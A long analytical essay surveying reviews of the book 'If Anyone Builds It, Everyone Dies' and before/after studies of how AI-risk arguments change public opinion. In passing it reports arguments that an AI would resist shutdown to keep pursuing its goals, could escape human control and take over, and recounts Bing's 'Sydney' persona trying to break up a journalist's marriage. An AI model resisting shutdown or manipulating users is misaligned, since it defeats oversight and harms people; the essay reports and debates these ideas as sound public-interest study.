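Dvd still had three questions. The first was why an AI would want to survive, and whether it would care about its weights or about the particular copy that is running. The second was why an AI with many goals would pursue any of them without limit. Dvd has no qualms about killing the mosquitoes in the back yard, but doesn't spray them because the pesticide would also kill butterflies and fireflies. The third was why there would be no period when an AI might be able to defeat humanity but might also lose.

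Yudkowsky and Soares reply to doubts about limitless goals that an AI with even one goal it can never fully satisfy would have a use for all spare matter. Dvd answers that people restrain themselves mostly because their goals conflict, not because they are satisfied. Other forum users defended the book against the criticism that it leaves out a middle period. They granted that a failed attack by a weaker AI might serve as a warning, but argued that people would still get only one try at the first system able to win reliably.

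Dvd could not find any argument in the book for why an AI would want to survive. The standard argument, which Russell illustrated with his coffee-fetching robot, is that an AI has to keep running to achieve almost any goal. The Swiss news site watson includes this argument in a summary of the book's case, *Wenn jemand sie baut, sterben alle*, and compares it to a driver's need to stop for fuel, whatever the destination. If a reader as careful as dvd can miss this step, many others probably do too.

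Below the review, a commenter asked whether dvd now saw at least a 5 to 10 percent chance that superintelligence would kill literally everyone. Dvd would not put a number on that, but agreed to at least 10 percent for something "very bad", such as more than half of humanity dying or suffering severely. The commenter had just mentioned 10 percent, which may have influenced this answer. Dvd would also press a pause button "instantly" if it had no side effects. Dvd gave no estimate from before reading the book, so any change is unknown.

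The third doubter, a Spaniard of about 40, had viewed AI doom as a speculative obsession among otherwise intelligent and honest people. In *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, another semi-outsider review*, the reviewer credits the book with clearing up several misunderstandings, takes the risk more seriously than before, and suggests an estimate of about 1 in 5. The reviewer says that would be "absurdly high" and would justify strong countermeasures, but ends the review with "I close the book not persuaded".

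This is consistent, because *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* claims near-certainty and 20 percent is far from that. The reviewer arrives at 20 percent by noting that well-informed people disagree strongly and that a layman has no principled way to decide between them, so the estimate doesn't come directly from the book's argument.

The Spanish reviewer also doubts the authors' authority because they do not train or test today's AI systems. The reviewer says the authors cite famous scientists as allies in some places and treat the whole field as reckless or naive in others. One commenter replied that engineers mostly learn to train better models, which is different from knowing how to control a superintelligence.

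### Recommending a book they disagree with

A researcher who used to work with Yudkowsky and Soares listened to the audiobook and reviewed it on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for people who want to do as much good as possible with their money and careers. He rejected the book's thesis, but he enjoyed the writing and thought the first two parts were the best explanation of the basic danger for a general audience. He advised people to skip the last part.

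His main objection is that *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* often limits its prediction to a superintelligence built with present methods, but sometimes drops that condition. He is sympathetic to the limited claim. But he thinks superintelligence may be decades away, and that by then researchers may have had years of practice with powerful systems that misbehave in visible ways. To support the unconditional claim, the book would have to show that this practice won't help enough, and he thinks it says almost nothing about that. He would have supported a weaker conclusion, that survival is uncertain and developers are not on track to make the risk extremely low.

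A reviewer for the online magazine The Argument had been debating Yudkowsky for years before she wrote *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*. She agrees with about half of the book's claims, including that people could not contain a superintelligence. She had reached that view separately, from her experience as a parent. A five-year-old who denies touching the superglue doesn't realize that the glue on his hands gives him away, and she thinks people plotting against a much smarter AI would make similar mistakes. She was uncertain before reading the book whether engineers can shape what an AI wants so that it doesn't kill people, and she remained uncertain afterward.

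She complains that the book barely defends two of its premises. One is that nobody can soon build a superintelligence that answers questions honestly but has no long-term goals of its own. The other is that waiting for more warning signs makes no sense. She still thinks a democratic society should not let companies try to build superintelligence, and hopes the book will lead readers to check what company leaders say they intend to do.

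Reviewers who recommend a book they disagree with are partly guessing how it will affect other people. The researcher on the Effective Altruism Forum says he is not very good at predicting how laypeople will respond. Clara Collier, in *More Was Possible*, her review for the magazine Asterisk, notes that the bloggers Scott Alexander and Zvi Mowshowitz also recommend the book to general readers, though they are much less certain of its main claim. She does not recommend it to them, because different accounts of how AI might take over lead to different policies.

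### Worried readers whom the book disappointed

Collier is a rationalist and worries about superintelligence herself. Her main complaint is that the book never really defends fast takeoff, the sudden jump in ability that Kraus also questioned. She counts two sentences on it in the introduction, yet she thinks the book's claim that humanity gets only one try depends on it.

Yudkowsky responded to an earlier version of Collier's essay by saying that his arguments do not depend on fast takeoff. The writer at watson read the book the same way and told readers that steady improvement would be enough for AI to overtake people. Yudkowsky is right if he means only that the danger is real, since slow progress could still end in a superintelligence nobody can control. But his claim that disaster is almost certain is much harder to defend if researchers will have years to learn from similar, weaker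 systems.

Collier also rejects one of the book's examples of strange AI behavior, "Sydney", a persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot that tried to break up a New York Times journalist's marriage. She says that a jealous chatbot is not very alien, and that developers have since made such outbursts extremely rare. She accepts that the developers' methods may fail on more capable systems, but thinks the book should have mentioned them. She adds that Yudkowsky already expected AI to have alien values in 2006, when he assumed that programmers would write AI systems by hand, so she doubts that his conclusion rests on AI being "grown, not crafted".

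Transformer's reviewer wanted a wake-up call but found the book a chore to read. He thought it never explains why an AI with strange goals would exterminate people, given that humans keep monkeys around. A commenter replied that the book's online supplement covers a similar question about horses, and that human activity endangers more than half of all primate species. The point about primates answers the monkey example well. But readers of the printed book may never look at the supplement, and The Argument's reviewer found searching it for missing steps in the reasoning exasperating.

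Another sympathetic reader, who had hoped the book would be a foundation text for public debate, was disappointed, as *Review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* explains. The reviewer found it more natural that training an AI to do something would make it want to do that thing. The reviewer also doubted that the book could support a mass movement, although its authors want 100,000 people to rally in Washington for a treaty. The reviewer thought that someone who had read the book still couldn't explain to a neighbor how an AI comes to have the wrong goals.

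A French commenter disagreed, arguing that people will join a movement without understanding the technology, and gave nuclear power as an example. In a Belgian poll he cited, 13 percent of respondents thought the water vapor from nuclear plants was radioactive gas, and another 20 percent did not know what it was. Campaigns against nuclear power have done well anyway. He may be right, in which case the gaps in the book's argument might do more to stop readers from agreeing with it than to stop them from acting.

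### Newspapers and magazines

Reviewers in the general press disagreed sharply about the book. Tom Whipple of The Times found its claims credible and hoped they were wrong. In The Atlantic, Adam Becker wrote that the book failed to make a scientific case. Grace Byron's Washington Post review, which the Las Vegas Review-Journal reprinted as *Could AI be a truly apocalyptic threat?*, called the predictions terrifying but not all equally convincing.

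Shariatmadari (2025), in *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review*, wrote in The Guardian that predictions of catastrophe often fail. Yudkowsky once expected nanotechnology to destroy humanity by 2010. But Shariatmadari added that someone who has raised false alarms can still be right, and that readers have "every incentive" to disbelieve this warning. McLauchlan (2025), in *Book of the Day* for the New Zealand Listener, gave several reasons for doubt: AI progress might stall, the cost of larger models might constrain it, and if superintelligence were a likely result of technological progress, alien versions should already have enclosed the stars to harvest their energy. Even so, he ended by asking readers how many chances they want to take with the future of the species. Steven Levy of Wired thought the scenarios too bizarre to be true but could not be sure.

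Several critics praised the writing but rejected the argument. Jacob Aron of New Scientist called the book extremely readable but its argument fatally flawed. Ian Leslie of The Observer thought it "a lot of fun" but doubted that superintelligence was likely to end humanity. The readable prose may still have led more people to finish the book.

### The examples people retell

Reviewers passed on the book's accessible explanations, which would have helped spread its argument whether or not they believed it. McLauchlan and watson both explain that developers grow AI systems instead of building them. McLauchlan also compares neurons, which fire at most a few hundred times a second, with transistors, which can switch billions of times. Datta, writing in the Indian newspaper Business Standard, found the first part of the book, on how AI systems come to be and what they might want, the most insightful.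 He was scared to realize that a superintelligence might destroy humanity without hating it.

But passages that impressed one reader often annoyed another.

| Passage | Who liked it | Who did not |
|---|---|---|
| People evolved a taste for sugar, then invented calorie-free sweetener | Transformer: elegant | dvd: unclear how literally to take it |
| A fictional AI escapes and destroys humanity | cipher: made the danger easier to accept | dvd: takes for granted that the AI wants to survive |
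| Why the Chernobyl reactor exploded | cipher: detailed and enlightening | Transformer: five misplaced pages |
| Parables that open the chapters | The Spanish reviewer: right for lay readers | dvd: distracting |
| AI developers talk like alchemists, not careful engineers | Transformer: incisive about developers' attitude to risk | Collier: real alchemists kept precise notes |

The sweetener example shows how an analogy can go wrong. Dvd extended the book's comparison with evolution, arguing that evolution favors reproduction and obesity reduces fertility, so a calorie-free sweetener may help people reproduce. Dvd knew that this was not the intended lesson, but complained that readers can't tell how far to take an analogy.

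The critics' most common complaint was that the book needed more about real AI systems or the specific difficulties of aligning them. Cipher, dvd, Transformer's reviewer and the disappointed reader who wanted a foundation text all made it. Dvd thought the book was best when it relied on facts, as in its discussion of odd strings of text that AI models handle strangely. People who write long reviews may care more about evidence than most readers do, but the complaint came from both newcomers and insiders.

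### What certainty gained and cost

Some readers objected to the book's confidence, which the Spanish reviewer found almost religious. The book argues that nobody can safely test a superintelligence, understand its thinking or correct a mistake once it has escaped human control, and the reviewer thought these were too many unlucky properties at once. Dvd thought the title set an unreasonably high burden of proof, since a disaster that killed most people would be bad enough.

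The same bluntness also attracted interest. Watson said the book allows no ifs, no buts and no shades of gray, and gave this as a reason to think its argument through. Dvd trusted Yudkowsky and Soares more because their demands were so costly to the industry. Scott Alexander's review describes MIRI as betting that the public is tired of cautious messages. Message tests can examine this more directly.

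Two of the three doubters finished the book unconvinced that superintelligence would kill everyone. All three would have agreed with Yudkowsky and Soares if the book had claimed only that superintelligence carries a serious risk of catastrophe. But a book with a milder title might have drawn less attention, and some of these people might never have read it.

### Sales, ratings and MIRI's own assessment

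Soares wrote in *Eliezer and I wrote a book* (2025) that he wanted public figures to start talking about the issue so that others would no longer feel they had to discuss it in hushed tones. MIRI reported some success by that standard in December 2025, saying that millions of people had viewed the authors' interviews and appearances and that mainstream coverage of the AI industry now routinely mentioned rogue superintelligence. It also said that journalists' reactions were often polarized. MIRI did not try to separate the book's effect from that of other news about AI.

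MIRI also wrote that it needed someone to measure which communications and arguments work. It published no survey of readers, and no independent survey appears to exist. There is also no public total for copies sold. Before publication, a forum user reported hearing a figure of about 5,000 advance orders in a question-and-answer session, but such orders come mostly from people who already know the authors. The bestseller rankings show that the book sold well compared with others that week, but they don't measure how many people read it.

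Apple Books shows an average rating of 4.7 stars from 78 customers. This is a small group who chose to read the book and to rate it, and their ratings measure how much they liked it. The Spanish reviewer, who was grateful for the book and plans to recommend it, might well have rated it highly without accepting its thesis.

Donations come closer to measuring action. MIRI's fundraiser brought in just over $1.8 million, well short of its $6 million target even if the $1.6 million in matching funds was additional. This is weak evidence about readers, though, because MIRI had no other fundraiser in the previous six years to compare it with and did not say how many donors had come to it through the book.

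### Who writes reviews

Most readers never publish anything about a book, and those who do are unusual in ways that affect the results. Five of the eight reviewers discussed at length were already worried about AI, so the book could do little to alarm them further. They judged it by how well it would persuade others, and often compared it with the book they would have written. A survey of such people would find almost no change in opinion, even if the book had a large effect on newcomers.

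The three doubters are a better guide to how newcomers react, but they aren't typical either. Dvd picked up the book because of Scott Alexander's review, and the Spanish reviewer had already read parts of *The Precipice* and taken online training sessions with a rationalist organization. Both posted on a forum full of Yudkowsky's admirers, where dvd had seen people wondering how outsiders were responding. Posting there could have encouraged them to be generous, although both criticized the book at length. The sample also leaves out anyone who found the title ridiculous and never opened the book.

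Endorsements are even more selective, because publishers print praise and leave out refusals. In *New Endorsements for If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a supporter of the book had expected few of the people who find the threat credible to say so publicly, especially under such a blunt title, but more did than expected. This suggests that some people already held this belief but had kept quiet about it until the book gave them an occasion to state it.

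The date of a review also matters. If cipher had stopped reading at page 49, only the first instalment would exist, and cipher would count as a reader the book failed to persuade.

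## Surveys taken before and after a talk or a short reading

Unlike a collection of reviews, a survey of everyone in a lecture hall includes people who were unmoved by the talk and would never have written about it.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey that Soares helped to run at a Harvard University event about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* on 11 March 2026. The audience answered the same questions at the start and the end of the evening. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, moderated the discussion. Soares summarized the book's case for about 13 minutes, Kestin questioned him for about 35, and the audience had another 13. Kestin had collected objections beforehand from colleagues and from people who work on AI safety. One was that language models learn from human writing, so they may understand human goals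 better than earlier kinds of AI would have.

The main question was how likely future AI is to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. Respondents chose one of seven ranges: under 5 percent, 5–20, 20–40, 40–60, 60–80, 80–95 and above 95. Each range also had a verbal label, such as "roughly a coin flip" for 40–60 and "more likely than not" for 60–80. Kestin and Soares asked people to assume that AI companies carry on largely without outside interference, so the answers are not quite the same as p(doom). Someone who expects governments to step in could choose 80–95 percent and still think humanity will probably survive.

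About 180 people attended. Of these, 129 answered the first survey and 113 answered the second. Kestin and Soares could match the two sets of answers for 89 people.

### The median and the mean

Kestin and Soares conclude that the median estimate "rose from 50% to 70%". The mean rose much less, from 50.5 to 56.9 percent.

To calculate these figures, they treated each answer as the midpoint of its range, so everyone who chose 40–60 counted as 50. The median, which is the middle of the 89 answers when sorted, could take only seven values, and the next value above 50 was 70. If 45 people were below 60 percent and 44 were above it, one person moving from the 40–60 range to the 60–80 range would raise the median by 20 points and the mean by about 0.2.

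The median exaggerates the change at Harvard because the median answer crossed just one boundary, at 60 percent. The mean is a better summary. Fifty-four people gave the same answer both times, and the 35 who changed their answers moved up by a net average of about 16 points. The number who put the risk at 40 percent or more rose from 51 to 58.

The ranges also distort individual changes. A change from 41 to 59 percent would not show up, while a change from 59 to 61 would count as 20 points.

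### Newcomers and experts

After the event, Kestin and Soares asked people how much they had already heard or read about arguments that advanced AI could threaten humanity's existence. The table gives their results as numbers of people instead of percentages.

| Familiarity before the event | People | Raised estimate | Same | Lowered estimate | Average change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
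| Nothing at all | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | not reported |
| A little | 15 | 9 | 6 | 0 | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 12 | 16 | 3 | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 7 | 24 | 1 | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0 | 8 | 2 | −4 |
| All | 89 | 29 | 54 | 6 | +6 |

Among the 15 people who had heard a little about the subject, 60 percent raised their estimate and nobody lowered it. Among the 10 self-described experts, nobody raised their estimate and 2 lowered it. Familiarity made no significant difference to estimates at the start of the evening, but by the end, those who knew least tended to be the most worried.

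The "experts" rated their own knowledge of these arguments as expert level, and did not necessarily work on AI. Kestin and Soares suggest that the experts may have got more out of the counterarguments, such as the one about language models. But only two of the ten moved, which is too few to support much of an explanation. If each was equally likely to move up or down, both would move down, as they did, a quarter of the time. The other eight did not move, probably because they had heard the arguments before.

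Attendees were asked how familiar they were with the subject only after the talk, which may have strengthened the pattern. Someone whom Soares had surprised could decide in hindsight that they had known little, while someone who heard nothing new could decide that they had known a lot. The students on the study-skills course misremembered their earlier skills in a similar way. Asking before the talk would have avoided this.

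### Confidence and priority

People's average confidence in their estimates also rose, from 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale. Confidence rose for 31 people and fell for 7. The average rise was largest, at 0.80, among those who had heard only a little about the subject.

People who raised their estimates also tended to become more confident. Kestin and Soares take this as evidence that these people had updated their beliefs and were not just confused. But someone who wanted to please the speaker could have reported both changes. Spending an hour on almost any subject may also make people feel they understand it better, whether or not they do.

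Kestin and Soares then asked whether people agreed with the extinction statement, quoted verbatim. Agreement rose from 93 to 96 percent, a difference of two people. Nearly everyone had agreed beforehand, so there was more room for change in how strongly they agreed. The share who strongly agreed rose from 73 to 85 percent. These results are weak evidence about salience, because nobody had to rank AI against other concerns.

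### The likelihood ratio

Kestin and Soares report a likelihood ratio of 3,734 to 1 for the rise in estimates. A likelihood ratio compares how probable the data are under two hypotheses. One hypothesis here is that each of the 35 people who changed their answer was as likely to lower it as to raise it, like a tossed coin. The other is that each had a 29 in 35 chance of raising it, which is the proportion who actually did:

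(29/35)^29 × (6/35)^6 ÷ (1/2)^35 ≈ 3,734

This makes the coin hypothesis very hard to believe. But Kestin and Soares chose 29/35 to fit the data, and no other proportion would have given a higher ratio. Someone who had to name the alternative in advance would not have known which proportion to pick.

One way to allow for that is to treat every proportion from 0 to 1 as equally plausible. Every possible number of upward movers, from 0 to 35, is then equally likely, so the chance of exactly 29 is 1 in 36. With a fair coin, the chance of exactly 29 is about 1 in 21,170. The ratio of the first chance to the second is about 588 to 1.

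That is still strong evidence against a coin flip. The adjustment matters more for the experts, where the published ratio is 4 to 1. Only two experts moved, so the number moving down could be zero, one or two. If those counts are equally likely, the chance that both move down is 1 in 3, compared with 1 in 4 for a coin flip. The ratio falls to 1.3 to 1, which is almost no evidence.

Neither ratio (3,734 or 588) shows that the arguments caused the rise, because both would be the same if all 29 people had raised their answers out of politeness. The calculation also treats the 35 people as independent, but they sat in the same room, where applause or laughter could have swayed several of them together.

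### Other explanations for the rise

The lack of a control group matters less here than it would for a book read over several weeks. The two surveys were little more than an hour apart, so outside news is very unlikely to have caused the change.

Demand effects are harder to dismiss. People answered the second survey just after listening to Soares, and they knew its purpose was to compare their views before and after the talk. Kestin and Soares think the survey's anonymity reduced the social pressure but did not eliminate it. Soares also had a stake in the result as speaker, co-author of the book and president of MIRI. The paper discloses his role and discusses many of its limits, but its abstract gives the median estimates and omits the means.

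Forty people answered only the first survey, and some of them may have left early because they were unconvinced. If all 40 had kept their original answers, the average rise would have been 4.4 points instead of 6.4. The rise would have disappeared only if those 40 had lowered their estimates by an average of 14 points. That seems unlikely, since only 6 of the 89 people who answered both surveys lowered theirs.

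The audience was unusually worried before the talk. Its average estimate was 50.5 percent, whereas AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 averaged 16.2 percent. In addition, 93 percent of the audience already agreed with the extinction statement, which Kestin and Soares also compare with 70 percent of American voters in a 2023 poll and about 40 percent of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. Even the newcomers began about as worried as the rest of the audience, so they can't represent newcomers in general, most of whom would not attend a talk with that title.

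Kestin and Soares did not survey the audience again later. The rise may have lasted for months or disappeared within a week.

### A debate with opponents on stage

The Munk Debates, a Canadian series, held a debate on 22 June 2023 in which both sides tried to win over the audience, whereas at Harvard Kestin had only raised objections. Bengio and Tegmark argued that AI research and development poses an existential threat, while LeCun and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argued that it does not. Beforehand, 67 percent of the audience sided with Bengio and Tegmark, and 92 percent said they were willing to change their minds. Afterward, 64 percent sided with Bengio and Tegmark, according to a comment below von Wendt (2023), *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*.

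That fall is too small and uncertain to show that the skeptics won. The voting system failed at the end, so the organizers collected the closing votes by email, and it is unclear how many people replied. Still, there is no sign of a rise like the one at Harvard. The difference may be due to having real opponents on stage, or to the cruder question, because a listener whose estimate went from 60 to 80 percent would probably have voted the same way twice. Switches in opposite directions also cancel out in the totals. Kestin and Soares could detect such switches because they matched each person's answers.

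Von Wendt, who is convinced that the risk is serious, suspects that LeCun benefited from sounding moderate beside Mitchell, who dismissed the danger entirely. He also thinks that almost everyone already knew Mitchell's points, such as that people have always feared new technology. Familiarity worked against LeCun and Mitchell with one commenter below his post, who liked their arguments better but moved toward Bengio, mainly because the other two had only made points the commenter already knew and accepted. That fits the Harvard results, where the people who had heard least about the subject moved most.

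### News articles and videos

In December 2022, the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns to reduce threats to human survival, surveyed 500 American and Dutch adults before and after they read a news article or watched a video about the danger from AI. It recruited them through Prolific, a paid survey panel, so they had not chosen to hear about AI. Across ten surveys of 50 people each, participants' average estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction within a century rose from 13.5 to 20.3 percent.

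The 6.8-point rise is close to the 6.4 points at Harvard, although the questions differ. But the panel started much lower, so its average grew by half, while the Harvard audience's grew by about an eighth. Panels have biases too, and a commenter on the Observatory's summary warned that Prolific's participants are unusually liberal and educated, and that 74 percent had voted for Joe Biden over Donald Trump.

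Demand effects are a problem here as well, because participants saw the extinction question again straight after the article or video.

The Observatory also classified each participant, counting a higher estimate as an effect and a lower one as no effect. If 20 of 50 people raised their estimates at random and 20 lowered theirs, this rule would count 40 percent of readers as affected by the article, even if the average did not change. The 6.8-point rise does not have this flaw, because decreases offset increases in an average.

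In April 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory repeated the exercise with 350 Americans and seven new items. The average estimate rose most, by 11 points, among readers of an article by Yudkowsky in Time. It rose by about 4 points for another Time article and for one from Fox News. The Observatory suggests that trusted outlets are more persuasive, since more than 80 percent of participants expressed some trust in Time, CNN, CNBC and The Economist, compared with about 58 percent for Fox News. But trust in Time can't explain why one of its articles raised the estimate almost three times as much as the other. Each article had 50 readers, so part of that gap may be due to chance.

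In December, about 7 percent of participants named AI as a possible cause of human extinction before reading or watching anything. In April, after months of news about ChatGPT, about 12 percent of a new group did. If the Observatory had let four months pass between its "before" and "after" questions, it would have attributed some of that increase to the articles.

### Wilson's three-minute readings

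Noah Wilson, in *Effective AI Outreach*, ran a pilot study with even shorter material. He thinks only a mass movement can make advanced AI safe, and he wanted to know which arguments would help to build one. He randomly assigned 100 Americans to read one of four texts:

- a summary of experts' concerns
- an explanation of how AI systems can take their goals too literally
- an analogy in which an eight-year-old inherits a trillion-dollar company and has to hire an adult to run it
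- a story in which people gradually lose control of AI

Participants took three minutes on average, including the time to answer the questions and enter their payment details. Afterward, 79 percent said the text had made them more concerned about catastrophic risks from AI: 27 percent slightly, 31 percent moderately and 21 percent much more. Another 19 percent reported no change, and 2 percent were less concerned. About four in five also said they had become more supportive of federal regulation. Wilson concludes that public concern responds strongly to brief explanations.

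Eighty of the participants came from Prolific. The other 20 were the researcher's friends and relatives, whom he thanks for months of conversation about AI risk. They may not have wanted to disappoint him.

Every participant read a warning, so Wilson can use the random assignment only to compare the texts with one another. The story about losing control scored highest, at 1.88 on a scale where 3 means "much more concerned", and the text about literal goals scored lowest, at 1.24. With 25 readers per text, differences of this size could easily arise by chance. Wilson also cites an effect size, a Cohen's f of 0.228, as evidence that the readings had a moderate impact on concern, but Cohen's f measures how much the four texts differed from each other. It would be zero if all four had raised concern by the same amount, even a large one.

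### Asking people whether they changed

Wilson did not measure how concerned people were before reading. He asked them to judge how their own concern had changed, with one answer option for "less" and three for "more". Someone who has worried about AI for years might tick "much more concerned" because it is the closest option to "very concerned".

The political scientists Graham and Coppock (2021) call this "response substitution" in *Asking About Attitude Change*. People who are asked how much their attitude has changed often report how strong it is instead. In one test, Graham and Coppock asked some participants directly whether a colleague's accusation of sexual harassment against Tony Cornish, a former Republican legislator in Minnesota, affected their support for him. Among Democrats, 87 percent said it made them less likely to support him, while most Republicans said it made no difference.

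In an experiment with other participants, only a randomly chosen group read about the accusation before saying how likely they were to support Cornish. Reading about it made almost no difference to Democrats, presumably because few of them would have voted for him anyway. Republicans who read about it were about 2 points less supportive, on a seven-point scale, than Republicans who did not. The direct question had therefore identified the wrong party as the one more affected. In 12 of 20 such comparisons, the direct question and the experiment showed effects in opposite directions. The *Errata On Graham and Coppock (2021)* does not change this count.

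Graham and Coppock found that letting people state their current attitude first reduced the problem, lowering the share who reported any change by 10 percentage points. They got better results by asking people for their present attitude and then how they would have answered if they had not known the information. People sometimes guess wrongly about that too, but their answers pointed the opposite way from the experiment in only 3 of the 20 comparisons.

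Taken at face value, three minutes of Wilson's texts changed four readers in five, while an hour with Soares changed the estimates of only about two listeners in five, including those who lowered them. Response substitution does not explain all of the difference, because people can become more concerned without changing their estimate of the probability, and the Harvard ranges concealed small movements. But Wilson's figure also doesn't measure how concerned readers were to begin with or how much their concern changed. "Slightly more concerned" could mean a move from 1 to 2 on a ten-point scale, or from 8 to 8.1. When the Existential Risk Observatory measured concern twice in its April study, the average rose by between 0.7 and 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 10, depending on the item.

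Wilson could have got a comparable figure without a survey beforehand by adding a control group and asking everyone how concerned they were.

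## Experiments on the public with headlines and arguments

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, included a control group, which Wilson's pilot lacked. The two University of Zurich political scientists recruited 10,800 people through Prolific in 2024, balanced the samples for political ideology and gender, and randomly assigned people to four groups. Three groups read five news headlines, each with a short introductory text. One group read about AI as a threat to human existence, another about its immediate harms, such as bias and misinformation, and the third about its benefits. The control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in content but not in style.

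The experiment ran three times, surveying 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Nobody took part more than once. Depending on the month, participants rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits in up to three ways: whether AI was capable of causing them, how likely they were within ten years, and how much they would matter if they happened.

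### Small effects and 69 hypotheses

The existential headlines led people to rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe. On a five-point scale, their ratings were higher than the control group's by 0.28 points in February and 0.25 in June.

| What people rated | Month | Scale | Difference | P value | Corrected P value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | February | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.005 | below 0.005 |
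| | June | 1–5 | +0.25 | below 0.005 | 0.01 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate risks | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.005 | below 0.005 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.27 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate risks | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.03 | 0.37 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate risks | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | below 0.005 | 0.051 |
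| | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.45 | 0.67 |

A P value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Researchers usually call a result significant when its P value is below 0.05. But Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. If headlines had no effect, 69 independent tests would still produce three or four significant results on average, and the chance of getting at least one would be about 97 percent.

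To allow for this, Hoes and Gilardi corrected the P values upward. The simplest correction multiplies each P value by the number of tests, which for the 24 hypotheses of the June experiment would turn 0.04 into 0.96. Their correction was milder and turned it into 0.25. The rise on the ten-point scale is therefore far from significant and could easily be chance, but both rises on the five-point scale remain significant.

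The effect was small on both scales, but its relative size also differed between them. The rise of 0.25 covers about 6 percent of the five-point scale, which is four steps long, while the rise of 0.31 covers about 3 percent of the ten-point scale.

It is also unclear what people meant by their ratings. For the capability question, they rated how likely AI was to "cause or be capable of causing" each problem. After the February experiment, Hoes and Gilardi realized that this wording might mix likelihood with impact, so they added separate questions about each. But all the effects they report for existential risk come from the capability question. Someone can accept that AI could cause a catastrophe and still think one very unlikely, so these results don't show that the headlines raised anyone's p(doom).

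### Do warnings of extinction distract from present harms?

Critics often say that the extinction warnings distract people from harm AI is already doing. Bender and Hanna argued this in Scientific American in 2023, as did an editorial in Nature that year. Nick Clegg, then a senior executive at Meta, also worried that speculative predictions would draw attention away from nearer problems.

If these critics are right about public opinion, people who read the existential headlines should have rated immediate harms lower than the control group did. In six of the seven estimates in the table, they rated these harms higher. Only one of those six differences was significant after correction, so there is also little evidence that the headlines made people more worried about immediate harms.

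The exception came in May, when people who read the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower. The corrected P value was 0.051, just short of significance, and a defender of the distraction claim could reasonably cite this result. But when Hoes and Gilardi asked again in June, with more people, the difference was +0.11. The 95 percent range, calculated from the P value, runs from about −0.2 to +0.4, which includes a slight distraction effect but not one as large as in May. In May, half the participants were British and each person rated one statement from each category, whereas in June everyone was American and rated all the statements. Either change might explain why the results differed.

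Hoes and Gilardi reject the distraction claim because they found no consistent fall in concern about immediate harms. Participants also rated immediate risks well above existential ones for capability and likelihood, whatever headlines they had read. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes states the conclusion more cautiously than the article's title does, saying that discussion of long-term risks does "not automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

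*Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a response on LessWrong, welcomes the finding but disputes the claim that people are more concerned about immediate risks. Biased AI systems already exist, so anyone should rate them as more likely than extinction. A person who thinks extinction has a 5 percent chance and biased hiring is certain may still worry more about extinction. Participants rated the two kinds of risk about equally for impact, which is odd if they took extinction literally. They could not use a ten-point scale to show that they thought one outcome would be thousands of times worse than another.

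The same response quotes Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist known for criticizing exaggerated claims about AI. Narayanan said that he had been wrong about distraction and had changed his mind more than a year before the article appeared. He separates the effect on individual opinions, which Hoes and Gilardi tested, from the effect on groups that lobby governments, and he thinks the evidence has gone against distraction in both cases. Since President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, he says, campaigners on existential risk and on present harms have often benefited from each other's work, even though they generally avoid working together.

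One commenter on LessWrong objected that the finding may hold only for people with a superficial interest in AI. Committed members of each camp often dismiss the other's concerns, and Yudkowsky himself has complained that smaller, modern issues derailed work on preventing extinction. Another commenter pointed out that news of present harms could instead distract people from worrying about extinction. Hoes and Gilardi's design could help test this, because one group read only about immediate harms and then rated existential risks. Their article discusses only the effects of the existential headlines, but they have made the data public.

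A further problem is that participants can rate extinction, bias and job losses all highly, whereas a senator with limited time has to choose among them. Hoes and Gilardi did ask some participants to rank the risks and to sign a petition for responsible AI development, although their article concentrates on the ratings. Their results make it unlikely that a few headlines about extinction cause the public to stop caring about present harms. Whether such warnings lead anyone to act is a separate question, and in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) doubt that they do.

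### Articles of 400 words

A team at Georgia State University tested longer texts in an experiment published in the journal Science Communication in 2025. In May 2024 it surveyed 3,165 American adults who matched the census for age, gender, education, region and race. Everyone read a one-sentence definition of AI. The control group then answered the questions, while the others first read a mock news article of about 400 words on either the benefits or the risks of AI. The two articles framed the same topics in opposite ways. The benefits article promised lessons tailored to each student, while the risks article warned that students might never learn to write properly.

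The article about risks had the larger effect. On a seven-point scale, people who read it rated AI's future impact on jobs, health care, public safety, education and quality of life 0.80 points lower than the control group did. The article about benefits raised the same rating by 0.40. On the question of whether AI's benefits outweigh its risks, the article about risks lowered the average answer by 0.67 and the article about benefits raised it by 0.24. The team reports the same two figures for support for further AI development, which may be a coincidence or a copying error.

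The negative article also increased support for federal regulation by 0.21 points, while the positive article did not reduce it. Readers of the negative article became more likely to say that scientists should understand all the problems that might arise before releasing more AI. They also lost some faith in science's ability to solve problems, even though the article was only about AI. A warning about one technology can apparently affect how people see others, which someone writing a book on AI risk may not intend.

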